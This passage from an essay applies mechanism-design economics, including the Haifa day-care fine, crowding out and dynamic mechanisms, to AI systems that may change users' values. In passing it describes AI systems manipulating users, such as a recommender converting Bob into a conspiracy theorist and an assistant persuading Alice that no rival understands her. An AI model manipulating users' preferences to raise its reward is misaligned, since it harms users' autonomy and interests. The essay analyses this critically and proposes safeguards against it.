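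A defender of meta-preferences can also reply that a preference can be legitimate even if a conversation helped to form it. A good interviewer may help someone develop a view, much as concerts helped Daniel develop a taste for jazz. This is fair, but it requires a way to distinguish good interviewing from bad, and using the interviewees' answers to do that would be circular. At least one rule about acceptable influence therefore has to come from somewhere other than those answers. It could be as modest as requiring interviewers to tell people accurately how their answers will be used, a rule the moral-graph chatbot appears to have broken.

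## Mechanism design when the mechanism changes what people want

Asking people about their preferences can change those preferences, and so can the rules of an institution. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. The parents' contract had no clause about lateness.

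For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In week five, six of the ten centres, picked at random, began charging parents 10 shekels (just under $3) for each child they collected ten or more minutes late. The other four never charged a fine. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was small but not trivial. In week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

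| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose for three or four weeks after the fine began and then settled at about twice its original level. Ending the fine did not bring it back down.

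Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and acknowledge that their data cannot rule out either, so their study does not establish that the fine made parents care less about the teachers.

In one, parents' preferences stayed the same, but they learned something about the owner. Before the fine, a parent who was late too often risked an unknown penalty, perhaps losing the child's place. When the owner set the fine at 10 shekels, parents concluded that nothing worse would happen, and cancelling the fine gave them no reason to think otherwise.

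The other explanation relies on social norms. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed late as generous and felt they should not take advantage of her. The fine turned her time into a service they could buy. This explains why lateness rose but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

Even the second explanation doesn't require a change in values. Parents might have cared about the teachers as much as before but now believed that the fine made up for the inconvenience. They would have been wrong, because the money went to the owner, not the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini write about a change in how parents perceived the situation and do not claim that the parents' preferences changed.

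A follow-up study could have tested this by observing the same parents after they moved to a centre with an unfamiliar owner and no history of fines. If their lateness came from what they had learned about the first owner, they should have become punctual again. If they had kept arriving late and had also started to keep their babysitters waiting, a change in values would have been more likely.

### Incentives that weaken other motives

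Economists say that an incentive "crowds out" a social motive, such as generosity or a sense of duty, when it makes that motive weaker or less effective, and "crowds in" the motive when it makes it stronger or more effective. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveyed fifty experiments and found that such effects were common, though crowding in appeared less often than crowding out.

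In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, people answered 50 IQ test questions for a flat fee. Those who also got a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who had heard nothing about payment for correct answers.

Paying people to do something can weaken their public spirit, though policymakers often assume that the two motives add up. Suppose that residents give 10 hours a month to looking after a park, and that a small payment would by itself attract another 3. If the motives add up, the park gets 13 hours. But if the payment also reduces what people do out of public spirit from 10 hours to 5, the park gets 8, which is 2 fewer than it got without the payment.

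Bowles and Polanía-Reyes list four ways an incentive can affect social motives. It can give people information about whoever introduced it, as the fine did if parents learned from it that the owner was mild. It can frame the situation in a way that suggests what behaviour is appropriate, as the fine did if parents came to see lateness as a purchase. It can offend people who dislike being controlled, and it can affect how people learn new preferences. Only the fourth is clearly a value change. The survey shows that incentives often change how people behave towards one another, but much of that evidence could reflect changes in what people believe about their situation.

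Economists have used these findings to improve policy. Bowles and Hwang (2008), in *Social preferences and public economics*, studied how to design incentives when the incentives themselves affect social motives, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that well-designed fines and subsidies can avoid crowding out or even reverse it. A planner who follows this advice will avoid making people less generous if that would reduce what they contribute. The planner would also have a reason to make them more generous by any method that worked, because the calculation includes how much people contribute but not how they became generous.

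### Rules for people with private preferences

The aim of mechanism design is to choose rules under which self-interested people with private information still produce a good outcome. Economists call a person's private information their "type", which is usually how much the person values each possible outcome.

Suppose an auctioneer wants a painting to go to whoever values it most but doesn't know how much anyone values it. One solution is to sell it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Someone who values the painting at 10 and bids 10 against a rival bid of 7 wins and pays 7. Bidding 8 would change nothing, and bidding 6 would mean losing a painting worth 3 more than its price. A mechanism like this is "incentive compatible", because people do best by truthfully reporting their types, which here are how much they value the painting.

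Designers can concentrate on mechanisms of this kind because of a theorem called the revelation principle. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where winners pay what they bid, people bid less than the painting is worth to them. The auctioneer could instead ask for their true values and bid for them, lowering each value by as much as the bidder would have. The result would be the same, and nobody would have a reason to lie, since a false report would only lead the auctioneer to place a worse bid for them. The same argument applies to any set of rules, as long as the designer can commit to following them, so the designer can always get the same result with rules under which people report truthfully.

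The argument also assumes that changing the rules does not change the types. Hwang and Bowles (2017) describe this as the approach of modern mechanism design, in which preferences come from outside the model and incentives work by changing the costs and benefits of people's actions.

Without that assumption, the revelation principle can fail. *Efficient incentives* (2024) cites a model by Bierbrauer and Netzer in which people's preferences depend on the actions available to everyone, as can happen when people care about one another's intentions. Giving away half a cake looks generous if the giver could have kept it all, but not if the rules required an equal split. Replacing a game with a request for everyone's type removes options that nobody was using, which can change how people feel about the outcome.

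### Truthful reports from a changed person

Incentive compatibility doesn't prevent a planner from changing how much people value a good before they report that value. In an invented example, a good costs 8 to make. The planner supplies it to anyone who reports a value of at least 8 and charges them 8, so nobody gains by lying. One person values the good at 10, but the planner can spend 5 to raise that value to 30 before asking for the report.

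| | Leave the person alone | Change the person |
|---|---|---|
| Value the person truthfully reports | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of making the good | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of changing the person | 0 | 5 |
| Net benefit, by the person's values when they get the good | 2 | 17 |
| Net benefit, by the person's original values | 2 | −3 |

A planner who counts the value that people actually get from the good will change the person's preferences, because doing so yields 17 rather than 2. The person reports truthfully either way. Incentive compatibility stops people from misleading the planner, but it does not protect them from a planner who alters their preferences before they report.

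The planner in the example is at least trying to benefit the person. A profit-seeking seller who knew the person's value could charge 10 without the change and 30 with it, so the change would also raise the seller's gain from 2 to 17. By the original values, the person would then be paying 20 too much.

The numbers are the same whether the planner spends the 5 on concerts where Daniel learns to listen or on the drugs that Elsa's cult gives her.

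One could treat a person's attitude to being changed as part of their type. Suppose the person would mind the change as much as losing 20, and the planner has to count that. The change now scores −3, so the planner leaves the person alone. But if the planner can first remove the objection by spending another 5, the change scores 12 and the planner makes it.

### Whose payoff a dynamic mechanism counts

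Some economists have studied mechanisms for people whose types change over time. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) surveys this work. In its general model, each person's type next period depends on their current type and on what the mechanism gives them, so the designer's decisions can affect what people will want later.

They define the best policy as the one that achieves

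$$W(\theta_t) = \max \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=t}^{\infty} \delta^{s-t} \sum_i v_i(x_s, \theta_{i,s})\right].$$

Here $x_s$ is the outcome the designer chooses in period $s$, $\theta_{i,s}$ is person $i$'s type in that period, and $v_i$ is how much that person then values the outcome. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later periods.

In the formula, each period is valued according to the type the person has in that period. Apart from the discounting and the sum over several people, this is the real-time reward that led the system to convert Bob. If the planner in the invented example supplied the good every period, with $\delta = 0.9$, a rise of 20 in the good's value from the next period onwards would be worth $20 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 180$ today, and the planner would be willing to spend up to that amount to bring it about.

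People in the model also judge their own futures this way. Someone deciding what to report today adds up what each future self will get, as valued by that future self. Original Bob would therefore look forward to being a conspiracy theorist if converted Bob enjoyed the videos enough. The model cannot represent a person who expects to enjoy the change but still objects to it. It avoids the vantage-point problem by assuming that people's earlier and later selves never disagree about the change.

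The best-known mechanisms for this setting solve the different problem of keeping people honest as their types change. In Bergemann and Välimäki's dynamic pivot mechanism (2010), payments leave each person with exactly what their presence adds to the group's total welfare. Because people gain only by increasing that total, they have no reason to misreport. In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) achieve honesty with payments that also sum to zero across participants.

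Pavan's *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, another survey, compares the two mechanisms. The pivot mechanism ensures that people are willing to stay in every period, while Athey and Segal's may not. This willingness may not protect people against unwanted change, because someone deciding whether to stay in the tenth period does so with preferences shaped by the previous nine.

Most of these models don't try to describe value change. Pavan notes that in most of the literature people's information evolves independently of the mechanism. When types do depend on what the mechanism does, it is usually because people are learning. In one kind of auction that both surveys cover, a bidder's estimate of what an item is worth to her changes only in periods when she gets to use it, moving up or down by a random amount. The same equation could describe Daniel after each concert, and it would fit equally well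 whether he was discovering a taste he had always had or acquiring a new one.

Bergemann and Välimäki also cover sellers who control what buyers learn. In the basic model, a seller earns more by letting buyers learn about the product than by keeping them ignorant. But Li and Shi constructed a case in which the seller earns even more by showing buyers a less precise version of the information. Buyers in such mechanisms report their types truthfully, although the seller has chosen what they know.

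The dynamic models assume that what people receive can change their types but reporting those types cannot. The moral-graph interviews suggest the second assumption is doubtful for values, since most participants found that answering questions clarified their thinking.

### Groups whose preferences respond to decisions

In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, Parkes and Procaccia (2013) studied a similar problem in groups that make decisions by combining their members' rankings. Their main example is MoveOn, an American advocacy organisation. When its staff choose a cause and campaign for it, members' opinions about the causes change, and this affects which cause the organisation should choose next.

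In their model, the state is the full list of members' rankings, an action is the choice of a cause, and a designer gets a reward that depends on both. One possible reward is 1 if the chosen cause is a Condorcet winner, meaning a majority prefers it to each alternative, and 0 otherwise. The designer looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time.

Parkes and Procaccia recognise that such a policy might be undemocratic, so they let the designer impose conditions from voting theory. For example, the designer can require the policy to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, or forbid it from choosing a cause when there is another that every member prefers.

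These conditions protect the members' current preferences but do not stop the designer from changing them. Suppose a third of the members rank three causes as climate, housing, schools. Another third rank them housing, schools, climate, and the rest rank them schools, climate, housing. Two thirds prefer climate to housing, two thirds prefer housing to schools, and two thirds prefer schools to climate, so there is no Condorcet winner and the staff may choose any of the three. If a climate campaign is the only one that would win over enough members to produce a Condorcet winner next month, the best policy is to campaign for climate now and collect the reward in every later month. This policy satisfies the condition every month, even though the staff created the consensus that earns the reward.

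Campaigners often try to win people over, and members of an advocacy group presumably expect it. The problem is that the model treats all ways of changing opinions the same. Unlike the moral graph, it does not account for whether the members have become wiser.

Much of the paper is about making the calculation feasible. With three causes and only ten members, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, possible lists of rankings. If all the members respond to campaigns in the same way, the designer only needs to know how many hold each ranking, which leaves 3,003 cases. Parkes and Procaccia prove that the best policy is practical to compute even for large groups, as long as there are few causes and few kinds of member. They assume that the designer already knows how each kind of member responds, but finding this out would be the main obstacle for an organisation that wanted to steer its members.

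Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, set out conditions identifying the reward functions that agree with utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. Their result helps a designer who wants to combine different people's preferences fairly, but whether the designer may change those preferences is a separate question.

### People who choose their own worldview

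The models so far treat preference change as something that happens to people. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues instead assume that people choose worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. This theory is the basis for the simulated users who adopted whatever tastes they expected their feed to satisfy.

When people in the theory think about the future, they give some weight to their current worldview and some to the one they expect to have. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that determines these weights "mindset flexibility". Suppose that someone gives a weight of $\lambda$ to the expected worldview and $1-\lambda$ to the current one, and could spend 5 to make the change in the planner example themselves. They would do so if

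$$(1-\lambda)\times 10 + \lambda \times 30 - 5 > 10,$$

which means if $\lambda$ is above a quarter. An inflexible person, with $\lambda$ at zero, would never pay for such a change. A completely flexible one would adopt whichever worldview made life most satisfying, rather like Elster's fox if the fox had known what it was doing.

This suggests a standard for welfare in which a planner could use people's own weights and change the preferences only of those who would have made the change themselves. Pettigrew's proposal also needs weights but has no formula for them, whereas economists might be able to estimate flexibility from people's choices.

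But the weights in the theory describe how people decide, and they may not be the right weights for judging how well someone's life goes. A planner who used them would be free to do much more to flexible people than to inflexible ones. The planner could also gain by making people more flexible first. Someone willing to adopt a worldview through reading and argument may not want another person to instil it.

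### What institutions can offer without a full criterion

None of this work supplies a test for legitimate value change. But economists have long experience with institutions that limit what powerful parties can do to others, even when nobody can define every abuse in advance. Four of these might help with AI systems: separating influence from scoring, fiduciary duties, competition and precommitment contracts. Researchers have worked out versions of the first for AI training. The other three seem to be only suggestions so far as remedies for value change.

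**Separating influence from scoring.** The planner in the example gains by changing the person who supplies the score. Giving the scoring to another department would not help if that department simply recorded the 30. The score must be one that the influence cannot raise. Path-specific objectives are designed to provide such a score, though Farquhar and colleagues tested them only in simple simulations. MONA relies on an overseer to notice the influence.

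A company could try something similar in its organisation, for instance by having a chatbot's evaluators use evidence that users' later satisfaction cannot affect. But as with population-based training, the incentive could return if the company chose which versions to keep based on revenue.

**Fiduciary duties.** The law requires trustees, and in some respects doctors and lawyers, to act in the interests of the people they serve and to avoid conflicts of interest. A similar duty would forbid the provider of Alice's assistant from profiting by making her easier to please. This would deal with the seller who spends 5 to charge 30, but not with the well-meaning planner, who makes the same change without keeping any of the gain. A court would also have to decide what Alice's interests were, and by her later values the soothing might have served them well. The duty is most useful where the provider's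 motive is the problem.

**Exit and competition.** Competition can protect people from some kinds of influence by making that influence unprofitable. Suppose a seller spends 5 to make someone value a good at 30, but a rival offers the same good for 8. The customer will buy from the rival, and the first seller will lose the 5. This discourages sellers from creating a taste that any seller can satisfy, but not from creating an attachment to their own product, which a rival cannot supply. For example, if an assistant persuades Alice that no other assistant understands her, its seller can recover what it spent on persuading her because she won't see a rival's assistant as a substitute.

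The same reasoning applies to good influence. A company that pays to teach Daniel about jazz cannot easily recover the cost if he can then listen to it anywhere. Competition by itself may therefore lead companies to teach too little and cultivate loyalty too much. Alice stays with her assistant partly because it has so much information about her, so letting people take their conversation history to a rival would weaken this effect, though it would not help anyone who no longer wanted to leave.

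**Precommitment contracts.** A user could sign a contract in advance that limits how an assistant may influence her, much as some gamblers lock their own betting accounts. The contract would also have to bind the provider. Dynamic mechanism theory generally assumes that designers can commit at the start to a contract for the whole relationship, but AI developers regularly replace their models and revise their terms. A contract that lasted for years would have to cover models that did not exist when she signed it.

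Such a contract would also be incomplete, like the one at the day-care centres, because nobody can list every kind of influence beforehand. A penalty for breaking it could then backfire. If a company had been avoiding manipulation partly because it feared an unknown reaction from users or regulators, it would learn the price from a small fixed charge for each proven case. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have made parents punctual. They mention that many American day-care centres announce a substantial late fee at the start of the year and increase it with the length of the delay. Few parents there seem to come late, although Gneezy and Rustichini did not study those centres systematically. To discourage manipulation, regulators could likewise set penalties before companies became used to manipulating people, and increase the penalties with the number of people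 affected.
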